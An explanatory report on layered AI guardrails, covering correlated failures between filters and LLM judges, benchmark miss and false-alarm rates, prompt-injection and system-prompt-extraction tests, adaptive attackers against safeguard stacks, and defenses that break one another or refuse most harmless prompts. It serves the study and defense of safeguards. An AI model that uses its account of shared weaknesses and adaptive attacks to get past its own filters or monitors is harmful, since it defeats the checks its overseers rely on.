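Two layers can have correlated failures even if they come from different companies and run on different machines. Littlewood and Strigini (2004) show why in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*. They consider two systems for detecting intruders in a computer network, each with its own probability of missing each possible attack, and assume that the two systems miss any particular attack independently. Averaged over all attacks, the probability that both miss is the product of their average miss rates plus the covariance between their miss probabilities. If the attacks that are hard for one system also tend to be hard for the other, the covariance is positive,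 and both systems miss more often than multiplying their miss rates would predict.

Suppose the retailer receives 1,000 improper requests, of which 900 are ordinary and 100 are hard, perhaps because the customer's story is unusually consistent. Each layer misses 4% of the ordinary requests (36) and 64% of the hard ones (64), or 10% overall. About 1 ordinary request and 41 hard ones get past both layers, so the joint miss rate is 4.2%, even though neither layer influences the other.

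The best-known evidence that some cases are hard for everyone comes from ordinary software. Engineers had proposed having several teams write the same program separately and letting the finished versions vote on each answer, hoping that the teams would make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, which reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it counted as complete. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th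 program, which had already gone through several million tests.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if their failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed together. One Irvine program failed on 97 inputs, and a particular Virginia program also failed on 94 of those, when fewer than one shared failure would be expected by chance. Some of the shared mistakes came from gaps in understanding. For example, to check whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one student measured the angle they form but forgot that it could be either 0 or 180 degrees.

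Knight and Leveson limited their result to the one problem they had used and granted that it did not show multiple versions to be useless. The programs were short, and most of the students had little professional experience. Supporters of the voting method attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The study's central finding has held up in newer settings. According to Ghanem's *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), two replications that year used AI coding agents in place of students and found substantial common failures.

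Shared training is another reason AI guardrails can fail together. Ghanem notes that two models may share training data, an ancestor model, a safety-training procedure, a vendor, or the surrounding tools and prompts. Using a second vendor removes only some of this overlap, since vendors train on much of the same public text. A deterministic check doesn't learn from that text, so it can complement an LLM judge better than a second judge can, at least for faults that code can recognize. This explanation fits Yang's results, in which a rule layer and a judge were roughly independent but two judges were not.

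Layers can also fail together because they rely on the same information. If the delivery record wrongly lists a parcel as lost, the judge and the employee who approves refunds will both accept the claim, however carefully they check it. Ghanem adds that a person who reads a machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of the machine. If the retailer's approval screen displays "judge: acceptable" above the refund, the employee will probably tend to miss the same errors as the judge.

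Engineers call it a common-cause failure when a single event disables several protections at once. Downer describes a British Airways Boeing 747 that lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean in 1982 after flying through volcanic ash. The industry had thought this so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. In 1989 an engine on a DC-10 exploded, and the shrapnel cut all three hydraulic systems. Ariane 5, a European rocket, broke up on its first flight in 1996 after its guidance computer and the identical backup shut down moments apart, both because of a number too large for them to handle.

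The retailer's equivalent might be one company that hosts the models behind both the filter and the judge. If both layers fail open, an outage at that company lets every request through. Suppose outages take up 1% of the time, and the two layers are otherwise independent, each with a miss rate of 10%. The joint miss rate is then about 2%, and outages account for about half of it.

An attacker may deliberately look for weaknesses that the layers share. Littlewood and Strigini discuss the internet's 13 root name servers, which sit at the top of the system that translates names into addresses. An attacker who has to guess a separate password for each server has to do about 13 times the work of breaking into one. But if all 13 have the same flaw, breaking into the other 12 takes almost no extra effort.

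An attacker also changes the mix of requests. In the example with ordinary and hard requests, an attacker who learned to send only hard ones would get past each layer 64% of the time and past both 41% of the time. The layers' misses are independent on that traffic, so their correlation ρ is zero, but the stack still fails almost ten times as often as before. A low correlation is therefore reassuring only if each layer's miss rate is low on the same traffic.

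### When an extra layer does harm

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that an added layer of protection can be worse than useless. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan warned that more guards might make the sites less secure.

One of Sagan's reasons is that an added part can cause the existing parts to fail. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes his illustration, which assumes for the sake of example that 40% of engine failures on an airliner are violent enough to destroy the other engines too. If each engine has a small probability p of failing on a flight, a plane with one engine crashes with probability p. With two engines the probability falls to about 0.8p, but with three it rises to about 1.2p, which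 is worse than having only one.

Guardrails can interfere with one another, as Model Armor templates do with the Gemini platform's built-in filters and Bedrock's tags do with the filtering of untagged text. In both cases, a developer who adds one protection loses another, possibly without noticing.

Sagan's second reason is what he calls social shirking, in which people take less care because they believe others will make up for it. He notes that engineers tend to overlook this because mechanical parts are unaware of each other. Filters and code limits are also unaware of each other, so only the people in a stack can shirk, such as the employee who assumes that the judge has already checked the refund. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects shirking in the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft. The crash apparently happened because someone had installed switches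 upside down, even though more than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft.

Third, people may take more risk because they feel protected. Sagan reads the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 this way. A joint in the shuttle's booster had two rubber seals, called O-rings, with the second as a backup in case the first leaked. The night before the launch, engineers worried that cold would affect the first seal. Four managers at the booster's manufacturer initially supported a delay, but changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the second seal. The cold stiffened both seals. Other accounts of the decision put more weight on pressure to launch or on NASA's habits in judging acceptable risk, so the case doesn't settle how much the backup mattered. A retailer might make a similar mistake by raising the employee's approval threshold from $50 to $200 because there is now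 a judge. Studies of developers would be needed to tell whether they behave like this.

Norman adds a fourth problem. The most dedicated workers will defeat any protection that stops them from doing their jobs, for example by propping open locked doors or writing down passwords. A stack that blocks 18.5% of honest customers gives the retailer's staff good reason to look for a way around it.

Researchers dispute how much weight these arguments deserve. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agrees with Sagan that the number of guards needs careful thought, but points out that nobody has measured the effects Sagan describes. In Sagan's model of shirking, each new guard takes 15 percentage points off every guard's effectiveness, so a force of six is completely ineffective. Bunn changes the model so that each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness to 85% of its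 previous level. The force then becomes far more effective than it ever does in Sagan's model, and never collapses. If the figure is 95% instead, the force soon approaches complete effectiveness. Extra guards can also make new safeguards possible, such as requiring two people to be present at all times. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated Sagan's three mechanisms and found support for two of them, but a simulation built on Sagan's hypotheses can't show how strong the effects are in practice.

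### What a correlated layer still adds

The joint miss rate can never exceed the miss rate of the better layer, because every joint miss is also a miss by that layer. So if a new layer leaves the other layers and the people around them unchanged, it can't make the stack miss more, and it usually helps. In the retailer's example with ρ = 0.4, the second layer cuts misses by more than half, from 10% to 4.6%, though independent layers would have cut them to 1%.

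Knight and Leveson's own data show the same thing. On average, one of their programs failed on about 702 of the million inputs. Their counts of simultaneous failures imply that two programs picked at random both failed on about 13. That is about 36 times as many as independence would predict, but only about 1/54 as many as for a single program. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites a partial replication by Hatton, who also found that failures were not independent and later showed that multiple versions could still be worthwhile.

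The two best guardrails therefore do not necessarily make the best pair, as Littlewood and Strigini argue for intrusion detectors. Suppose the retailer can use only two layers. Two LLM judges that each miss 5%, with ρ = 0.6, have a joint miss rate of 3.1%. Replacing one judge with a rule layer that misses 15%, but independently of the other judge, cuts the joint miss rate to 0.75%, about a quarter of what it was, even though the rule layer alone misses three times as much as the judge it replaces.

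### The number that theory cannot supply

All of these comparisons depend on ρ, and we cannot work out its size in a given stack from theory. The retailer's 0.4 was an assumption. Littlewood and Strigini's model explains why ρ is often positive, but using it to calculate ρ requires the probability that each layer misses each possible attack, which they call "in practice unknowable".

Developers can measure the layers together. Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring each kind of attack separately, because an average over a mix of attacks hides the hard cases, and attackers control the mix. For pairs in which one model writes code and another checks it, Ghanem proposes dividing the rate at which flaws escape both models by the rate expected if the two failed independently. A ratio of 1 means that they are independent. The same calculation for the retailer's two layers gives 4.6.

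The retailer can feasibly test whether two ordinary guardrails fail independently. If it ran 1,000 improper requests past both layers, it would expect about 10 joint misses under independence and about 46 with ρ = 0.4, a difference it could easily detect. Such a test is not feasible for very small failure rates. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. The retailer would need well over ten billion improper requests to check in the same way whether ten layers fail together only once in ten billion cases.

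## Tests of single guardrails

To calculate a joint miss rate, a developer first needs a miss rate for each layer, and the obvious source is somebody else's test. Guardrails get excellent scores on some of the many existing tests, but the retailer's customers don't write the same prompts as the testers.

### Familiar prompts and new ones

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten public guardrail models on 1,445 English prompts, 935 harmful and 510 harmless. The models come from companies such as Meta, Google, IBM and Alibaba. Young, who works at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, took 1,300 of the prompts from public collections, which the companies could have used in training. Young wrote the other 145 for the study and made the harmful ones less blunt. The table shows five of the ten models. Replies without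 a usable verdict count as errors.

| Guardrail model | Errors on harmful prompts | Errors on harmless prompts | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B (Alibaba) | 18.0% | 8.8% | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard-7B (Allen AI) | 22.0% | 8.2% | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B (IBM) | 22.9% | 12.0% | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B (IBM) | 50.1% | 34.3% | 56.2% | 49.7% |
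| LlamaGuard-3-8B (Meta) | 78.2% | 2.7% | 51.1% | 24.8% |

Every model did worse on the new prompts, and the one with the best overall score had the largest drop. Some of the drop comes from the mix of prompts. About 93% of the new ones are harmful, against 62% of the public ones, so a model that rarely blocks anything loses accuracy on the new set even if its miss rate stays the same. This explains nearly all of LlamaGuard-3-8B's drop. Young's counts imply that it caught about a fifth of the harmful public prompts and between 19% and 27% of the harmful new ones. The mix doesn't explain Qwen3Guard's result, because by the same calculation its miss rate rose from about 10% to between 64% and 71%.

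Young suspects but can't prove that Qwen3Guard saw the public prompts in training. The new prompts may instead be harder. The margin of error on 145 prompts is about 8 points either way, too small to account for the drop. Young advises developers to look for a small gap between the two scores, but relying on the gap alone is risky. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B has the smallest gap because it got about half the harmful prompts wrong in both sets. It also answered the prompt instead of judging it in 11.1% of its replies. An application that blocks only when it finds the word "unsafe" would probably let those prompts through.

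*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) examines how such gaps arise. Fomin, who works at the security vendor Zenity, used 18 datasets to train small classifiers to tell attacks from ordinary prompts. Usually, a classifier is trained on part of each dataset and tested on the rest. Fomin also held out whole datasets, so that the classifier had seen nothing from the source of the test prompts. On the six datasets that allowed a direct comparison, accuracy was 1 to 25 points lower when the whole dataset was held out.

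A likely reason is that each dataset has a recognizable style, and many contain only attacks or only harmless prompts. A separate classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. A guardrail can therefore score well by learning the style of a benchmark's attacks, which won't help it screen prompts from the retailer's customers. Fomin does not conclude that this is the cause, because removing the most dataset-specific features barely changed the scores.

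A newer and broader comparison shows how much the choice of prompts matters. In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) tested 33 systems from 17 developers. They had a grant from the UK AI Security Institute, and none of them works for a guardrail vendor. Their input-filter test used 1,400 prompts, each clearly harmful or clearly harmless. Qwen3Guard-8B caught 94.9% of the harmful ones with no false alarms, although it had caught only about a third of Young's new harmful prompts. Waibl and colleagues used a stricter setting, but this probably explains little of the difference, since the model also did well on Young's public prompts.

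Waibl and colleagues also found that their own benchmark gave one model an unfair advantage. In the first run, a small Mistral model scored about 97%, well ahead of the other systems, but a different Mistral model had generated some of the test prompts. After the team used an unrelated model to reword those prompts, the small model's score dropped to 94%, while no other system's score changed much.

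### Verdicts that change with the surrounding text

Most benchmarks test a guardrail on a question by itself. The retailer's agent might combine a customer's message with the returns policy and some order notes, and a filter placed after that step has to classify all of that text together.

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) measured how adding harmless text to a question changes the verdicts of three versions of Meta's Llama Guard and two OpenAI models instructed to act as judges. Each guardrail judged 6,795 harmful questions, once alone and once with five harmless passages from Wikipedia. The passages changed the verdict on an average of 10.9% of the questions, ranging from 3% to 24% by guardrail. Of these changes, 72% turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and the average miss rate rose by 7.3 percentage points. When the guardrails judged a model's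 answers instead of the questions, the passages changed 8.4% of verdicts. Some of the researchers work at Oracle or AWS, which sell cloud AI services, but none work at Meta or OpenAI.

The passages also changed about 14% of verdicts on 1,569 harmless questions, but two thirds of those changes were corrections, so false alarms fell. She and colleagues suggest that harmless reference text may push a guardrail toward "safe" whatever the question is. If so, a retailer that tested its filter only on honest customers would see an improvement and might not notice that the filter had become worse at catching dishonest ones. Instructing the guardrails to ignore the passages helped only a little, and for four of the five input guardrails it increased the share of changes that were mistakes.

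### Two kinds of error

A miss rate means little without a false-alarm rate, because a filter can avoid all misses by blocking everything. Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* reports both rates for three large, unnamed cloud platforms. Unit 42 is the research team of Palo Alto Networks, a security company that sells its own AI protection products. The team set every filter to its strictest level and tried 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 attacks chosen from a public benchmark because they had worked before. The tests ended before March 10, 2025, so the filters have probably changed since.

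| Platform | Attacks the input filter missed | Harmless prompts it blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 9% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 7% | 13.1% |

(Elsewhere the study reports Platform 1's misses as 41%.) Platform 3 stopped two more attacks than Platform 2 but raised 125 more false alarms. Math questions made up 95 of Platform 3's 131 false alarms, so a shop might see far fewer and a tutoring service far more.

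Unit 42 also tested the output filters with the input filters switched off. The model, which was the same on all three platforms, refused 109 of the 123 attacks by itself. That left 14 harmful answers for each output filter to catch, and the three filters missed 5, 1 and 6 of them. Platform 3's filter therefore missed 43% of the harmful answers it needed to catch, though this figure is rough because it is based on only 14 cases. The platform as a whole let through only 6 of the 123 attacks, or 5%, because the model had refused most of them. A retailer with a less cautious model would depend far more on the output filter.

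A guardrail's threshold, which is how suspicious an input must be to trigger an alarm, sets the balance between missed attacks and false alarms. The wording of an LLM judge's instructions can also shift that balance. Fomin tested one judge with four versions of its instructions on prompt injections in outside material, such as emails. One version caught 11% of them with 1.4% false alarms, and another caught 93% with 18.9%. A developer who reads only that "an LLM judge" caught 93% doesn't know which instructions to use or how many honest customers the judge would block.

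A detector's measured false-alarm rate also depends on the harmless prompts in the test. In Waibl and colleagues' comparison, the commercial detector Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of attempts to bypass a model's safety rules, but it also flagged 81.9% of the harmless prompts, which imitated the form of an attack. Few of the retailer's customers write that way, so the false-alarm rate on their messages would probably be much lower.

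### A perfect score for a narrow property

One output filter never failed in tests against a persistent attacker. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) compares nine configurations, from no defense to all defenses combined, over more than 20,000 attacks on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers put three secrets, including an access token, into the model's system prompt and turned off its built-in safety filters. A second model tried to extract the secrets, making ten attempts per round and adapting to the replies.

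Four of the defenses relied on the model to protect itself, for example by telling it never to reveal credentials. All four allowed a severe leak, the first in round 49 and the last in round 277. An input filter that combined pattern matching with an LLM judge failed sooner, in round 39. A short test would have been misleading, because the defense that lasted until round 277 had leaked nothing worse than a phrase of its instructions in a separate 25-round test.

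The output filter is ordinary code that blocks any reply containing a piece of the system prompt. It leaked nothing in 15,000 attempts. (The paper describes six runs of 5,000, which would make 30,000, but only three of them used the filter alone.)

The filter searches replies for exact pieces of text, and the program that scored the experiment detected leaks the same way. A reply that disclosed a secret in altered form would have passed the filter and then counted as safe. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their test is good evidence that the model never got a word-for-word copy past the filter, but it can't show that no secret got out. It also gives no false-alarm rate, because every message came from the attacker. If the retailer kept a discount code in its system prompt, such a filter would stop the agent from printing the code as written, but not from issuing an improper refund.

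Most of the authors work at Swept AI, which sells tools for testing AI systems. The paper advises companies to restrict sensitive AI systems to trusted staff until tools like Swept AI's have verified their defenses, which could benefit Swept AI. The company has less to gain from the paper's main recommendation, to enforce security rules in code, because any developer can write a filter like this one without buying anything.

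### Categories and languages

An average score can hide which attacks a guardrail was built to catch. In Fomin's tests, Llama Guard caught 97.4% of openly harmful requests but only 27.4% of prompt injections in outside material. PromptGuard 2, another Meta model, caught every attempt to extract hidden instructions but only 36.7% of the harmful requests. The retailer's biggest worry may be a polite lie about a lost parcel, which contains no harmful content and needn't attack the model, so we can't predict from these percentages whether a filter would catch it.

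Guardrail performance also varies by language. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, tested 20 models in English and seven Southeast Asian languages, using prompts that native speakers wrote or checked. They mainly scored models on a 100-point scale for how well they separate harmful from harmless text across all thresholds. Models scored 5 to 6 points lower on average in the Southeast Asian languages than in English, and did worst in Tamil and Burmese. Llama Guard 4 scored 8 points lower on general prompts and about 10 points lower on prompts about local culture. The team includes a researcher from Google, which makes several of the tested models.

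English isn't always the safest language, though. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) examined models' own refusals, not separate guardrails, and found that 22 of 61 model configurations were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training text.

A guardrail's scores can change with the language its policy is written in. In *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, a small 2026 test, Mozilla.ai used its own software to check answers to asylum seekers' questions against the same policy in English and in Farsi. With the guardrail Glider, 36% to 53% of scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale, depending on which model had written the answers. A second guardrail, FlowJudge, scored much more consistently, but it gave nearly every answer a high score.

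### When attacks are rare

Test sets contain many attacks because a test with very few would give little evidence about how often a guardrail misses them. About 65% of Young's prompts were harmful. Real customers are mostly honest, so at the same error rates, a larger share of alarms would be false in real use than in the test.

Suppose 1 in every 1,000 messages to the retailer is an attack, and the input filter detects 90% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Of 100,000 messages, 100 are attacks, and the filter flags 90 of them. The other 99,900 are ordinary, and it flags 999 of those. Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms, or about 8%, are real. In a test with equal numbers of attacks and ordinary messages, 99% of the same filter's alarms would be real. In general, if a share b of messages are attacks, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is:

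db / (db + f(1 − b))

When attacks are rare, the false positive rate matters far more than a few extra points of detection. At 1 attack per 1,000 messages, Unit 42's figures imply that about 13% of Platform 2's alarms would be for real attacks, compared with only 0.7% of Platform 3's, even though Platform 3 catches slightly more attacks.

*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to defenses against faked media. With the retailer's detection and false-alarm rates but 1 attack per 100 interactions, 47.6% of alarms are real. Because developers rarely know the true attack rate, the paper recommends reporting the result for a range of plausible rates. It also notes that checking only high-value decisions can raise the share of attacks among the cases checked. The retailer could do this by screening only refund requests.

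For people who monitor computer networks, an alert is even less likely to signal a real attack. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites measurements from a real security center that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01%, or about 2 to 13 a day, were true attacks. Nearly half of the alerts had correctly matched activity that turned out to have a business reason.

A filter whose alarms are 8% real may still be worth having, depending on what an alarm triggers. If each alarm blocks a customer, the retailer turns away 999 honest people to stop 90 attacks. If each alarm instead sends the message to an employee, the employee reads about 12 messages for every attack found, which may be a reasonable amount of work when money is about to leave the company.

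## Tests of whole stacks

Tests of single guardrails can't show whether two layers miss the same cases. In 2026, several research teams published tests of layers in combination.

### Two judges, or a judge and a rule layer

Yang used 1,119 written examples of actions an agent might propose, such as commands to run on a computer. According to their labels, a guardrail should block 560 of them, allow 379 and warn about 180. Yang left the 180 warning cases out of both error rates. Five layers checked every action: the 174 pattern rules, three Claude models and a model recorded as GPT-5.5. Each could return "allow", "warn", "block" or "review", which sends the action to a person.

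Two of the judges, Claude Haiku and Claude Opus, each missed 59 of the 560 actions, or 10.5%. If their misses were independent, they would both miss 1.1% of the actions. In fact, they both missed 29, or 5.2%. This implies a correlation of about 0.43, close to the 0.4 assumed earlier for the retailer's filter and judge.

By itself, the rule layer missed 13.4% of the actions, more than either judge. But only 7 actions, or 1.3%, got past both the rule layer and Opus, close to the predicted 1.4%. Adding the weaker rule layer to Opus therefore helped much more than adding another judge as good as Opus.

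Miss rates differ from layer to layer, which makes joint miss rates hard to compare across stacks. Yang therefore converts each one into a number of equivalent independent layers:

ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and g is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates, which for two layers is the square root of their product. The formula works because n independent layers that each miss a share g of cases would together miss gⁿ, and dividing the logarithm of gⁿ by the logarithm of g gives n. For Haiku and Opus, g is 0.105, so n is ln(0.052) / ln(0.105) = −2.96 / −2.25, or 1.32, which makes the two judges together equivalent to about one and a third independent layers. For the rule layer and Opus, n is 2.06, slightly more than 2 because they shared slightly fewer misses than independent layers would.

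Two layers with equal miss rates score 1 if they miss exactly the same cases. If their miss rates differ, the lowest possible score is higher than 1, so readers need to compare each pair's score with that pair's minimum. The minimum for the rule layer and GPT-5.5, for example, is 1.36.

The other pairs followed the same pattern. Any two judges together were worth 1.21 to 1.57 layers, and the rule layer plus a judge was worth 1.80 to 2.13. All four judges together were worth only 1.79, though that figure rests on only five joint misses. Changing vendors helped little. When Yang added a fifth judge, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on two of the three collections of actions, its pairings with the other judges were worth 1.31 to 1.43 layers.

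Judges also make the same mistakes on other tasks. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models labeled about 1,000 items, and all nine got the same 51 wrong. If their errors were independent, all nine would be expected to get the same item wrong less than once. The nine votes were worth about 2.18 independent ones, by a different formula from Yang's.

### A better layer that adds nothing

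Yang also tested the effect of improving a layer already in the stack. An extra pack of rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.4% to 10.0%. But when Yang added the rule layer to a stack of three judges, the pack made no difference to which of the judges' missed actions it caught. Nearly all of the pack's new catches came from one collection, and all four judges had already caught those.

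A retailer that bought such a pack would see its rule layer improve by a quarter, but its stack as a whole would stop no more bad actions than before. A crude list of 50 patterns that missed 85.7% of the actions still caught a few that three judges had let through. Yang tested only one pack, so we can't conclude that extra rules are usually redundant. But a layer's own miss rate is a poor guide to what it adds to a stack.

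### Counting "review" as a catch

All the figures above count "review" as a catch. The GPT-5.5 judge gave that answer for 47 of the 560 actions, while no other layer gave it for more than 17. Counting "review" as a miss raises GPT-5.5's miss rate from 1.4% to 9.8%, which makes it about as good as the other judges instead of easily the best.

The other four reversals follow from this one:

- GPT-5.5's misses had seemed less correlated with the other judges' misses. Under the stricter count, they were about as correlated as the rest.
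- Its apparent advantage as a judge from a different vendor fell by half.
- As a fourth judge added to the three Claude models, it caught 13 more actions instead of 21, because the other 8 were answers of "review".
- The rule layer plus a judge significantly outperformed two judges in all 12 comparisons, not just 6.

The lenient count always made the judge that deferred most often look better. That count would be appropriate for the retailer only if refunds marked "review" were held for an employee who then decided correctly. Yang reports both counts because the study had no human reviewers.

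### How far Yang's result carries

The rule layer and all three collections of actions come from AgentTrust, Yang's own project. The project had tuned the rules on one collection and patched them after seeing another. On those two, the rule layer missed about 6% of the actions it should have blocked. On the third, which covers unfamiliar material such as cloud services and databases, it missed 46 of 87, or 52.9%. A layer with that miss rate stops only about half of what the other layer lets through, even if the two are independent.

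Yang also tested the layers on a collection of risky commands from another research team. Every layer missed most of them, and the overlap between the rule layer's misses and the judges' misses was about midway between the amount expected if they were independent and the maximum possible. Rules and judges therefore don't always fail independently.

Even on Yang's own collections, independence is not established, because failing to find a correlation does not show that there is none. Before collecting the final judge verdicts, Yang set a limit on how strongly two layers' misses could be correlated and still count as independent. The data were too uncertain to show that any pairing of the rule layer with a judge fell within that limit. A looser limit could not establish independence either, because two judges whose misses were clearly correlated also met it.

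The individual miss rates were also fragile. In 50 of the 112 batches that Yang sent to Claude Opus 5, an older version of Opus did the work, and usually only one field in the response showed this. When Yang repeated the test with fixed model versions and a slightly different setup, the Sonnet judge missed 21 actions instead of 95, but its false alarms rose from 4 to 76 out of 379. In both runs, though, two judges overlapped far more than a judge and the rule layer did.

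### An attacker who works against the stack

The actions in Yang's test were fixed in advance, but a real attacker can try again after each refusal. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested stacks against an automated attacker that knew which safeguards it faced and adapted to them. The attacker tried to make two older open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B, comply with 100 harmful requests, with three separate attempts at each request.

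The seven safeguards were a guard model (a language model trained to screen prompts and answers), a filter for improbable text, a statistic for unusual text, two classifiers that read the chat model's internal activity, a system prompt that encourages refusal, and a procedure that takes a vote over several altered copies of the prompt. The results below are for Vicuna unless otherwise noted. With no safeguards, the attacker succeeded in 74% of attempts.

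Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three quantities that are easy to confuse:

- **Same behavior:** whether the same harmful requests get past two safeguards when the attacker works against each one separately. The attacker can use different wording each time.
- **Same input:** whether two safeguards both let through one identical prompt. The formula for the joint miss rate is about this quantity, and Yang measured it for agent actions.
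- **Assembled stack:** how often the attacker succeeds against all the safeguards running together. This is what a company that deploys the stack actually faces.

None of these measures can replace another. For instance, two safeguards might both fail on the same request but on different wordings of it, with each able to catch the wording the other missed. They would then share a weakness by the same-behavior measure but not by the same-input measure.

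Among the 15 pairs that didn't include the guard model, the same-behavior correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. But when Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the attack repeatedly against Vicuna with no safeguards, the runs correlated with each other at 0.62 on average. The model complies with some requests more readily than others, and this accounted for about 71% of the correlation between safeguards. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that any particular pair shares a special weakness.

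When all seven safeguards were given the same 800 attack prompts, two blocked none, one blocked 7 and one blocked 30. The two that blocked none had a correlation of 1 because both let every prompt through. A developer who saw only that correlation might conclude that the two safeguards were weak against the same kinds of attack, when neither had blocked any attack at all.

The table shows how often the attacker got past each assembled stack. The prediction is the share of requests on which every safeguard in the stack failed when attacked separately.

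| Stack | Predicted | Best member alone | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven safeguards | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| Six, without the guard model | 47% | 65% | 57% |
| Improbable-text filter + unusual-text statistic | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Both internal-activity classifiers | 67% | 73% | 75% |
| One internal-activity classifier + refusal prompt | 67% | 73% | 76% |
| Unusual-text statistic + voting procedure | 59% | 65% | 66% |

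None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member. They did at most 2.7 percentage points worse, which could easily be chance with 300 attempts each. The rule that a joint miss rate can't exceed the better layer's miss rate applies to a fixed set of inputs, but here the attacker searched for new prompts against each pair.

The six-layer stack let through 57.3% of attempts, compared with 64.7% for its best single safeguard. The predicted rate was 47.3%, so less than half of the expected improvement appeared. That prediction already accounted for overlap between the safeguards. Multiplying the six individual rates, which assumes the safeguards are independent, would have given about 14%.

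Most of the seven-layer stack's protection came from the guard model. The guard model alone let through 3.0% of attempts, and all seven layers together let through 2.3%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

But the other six safeguards made the model much less useful. Of 100 harmless prompts, Vicuna refused 8 with no safeguards and 26 with the guard model alone. Sixty of the prompts were refused by at least one safeguard used alone, so the whole stack would be expected to refuse 60, or 81 if the refusals were independent. It refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. On 400 harmless prompts from a benchmark of over-cautious refusals, the predicted refusal rate was 90%, and the stack refused 398.

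So adding six safeguards to the guard model would more than triple the false refusals without measurably improving security, at least against this attacker. A shop would soon turn off a stack that refused 83% of its honest customers.

The guard model's strength also depended on the attacker. A second automated attacker, which worked differently and made about a thirtieth as many tries, got past it in 19% of attempts, though it did worse than the first attacker against every other safeguard. If the retailer tested with only the first attacker, it would keep the right safeguard but expect about six times as much protection as it would get against the second.

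Llama-2 refuses requests much more readily, which left less to measure. The six-layer stack let through 6.3% of attempts, compared with 5.3% for its best layer alone and a predicted 1.3%. The seven-layer stack let through none of 300 attempts, but it also refused every harmless prompt. Both models are small and old by current standards, and each attack was a single message to a chatbot, so the percentages may not apply to a modern agent.

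### Layers that break one another

The 23 unexplained refusals suggest that the safeguards interfered with one another. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) traced this kind of interference step by step in *DefenseComposer*. They tested 65 arrangements of one to four defenses, drawn from 13 published defenses against prompt injection, plus an agent with none. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and carried out simulated banking, travel, office and messaging tasks. The study comprises 26,222 runs, including further checks.

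| Defenses | Harmless tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 13.3% |
| Boundary markers + limits on available tools | 77.5% | 0.4% |
| Action checker + text cleaner | 50% | 0.0% |
| Untrusted-text markers + two text cleaners + action checker | 5% | 0.0% |

The four-defense stack stopped every attack, largely because its agent could hardly do anything. The agent failed 38 of 40 harmless tasks, and Chen and colleagues attribute 30 of those failures to interactions between defenses. A developer who looked only at the number of successful attacks would choose this stack.

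Most of the trouble arose where one defense passed text to the next. Sometimes a defense removed or reworded information that a later one needed, and sometimes the markers it added corrupted a file's identifier. Similarly, the retailer's text cleaner could delete a line from the delivery record because it resembles an instruction, when that line is the only evidence that a parcel was lost. The judge would then find no support for the refund and reject an honest customer's claim, even though both layers worked as designed.

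After these handoffs were repaired, the agent with all four defenses completed 35% of harmless tasks, up from 5% but still less than half as many as the undefended agent. When Chen and colleagues wrote attacks for each specific stack, the two extra defenses didn't improve security. The attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against both the four-defense stack and the pair that used boundary markers and tool limits.

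In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) found a simpler kind of failure while testing four defenses for an agent's long-term memory. One of them checks each stored memory before the model reads it. When Bhowmik stacked the defenses by wrapping them around one another, this checker lost direct access to the stored memories and failed on every question.

The failure caused a crash, so Bhowmik noticed it and fixed it before the reported runs. If the code had failed open instead, the checker would have seemed to be working and finding nothing to remove. An earlier version of Bhowmik's code did fail open in another way. When a call to the model behind a defense kept failing, the code recorded the text as harmless or trusted.

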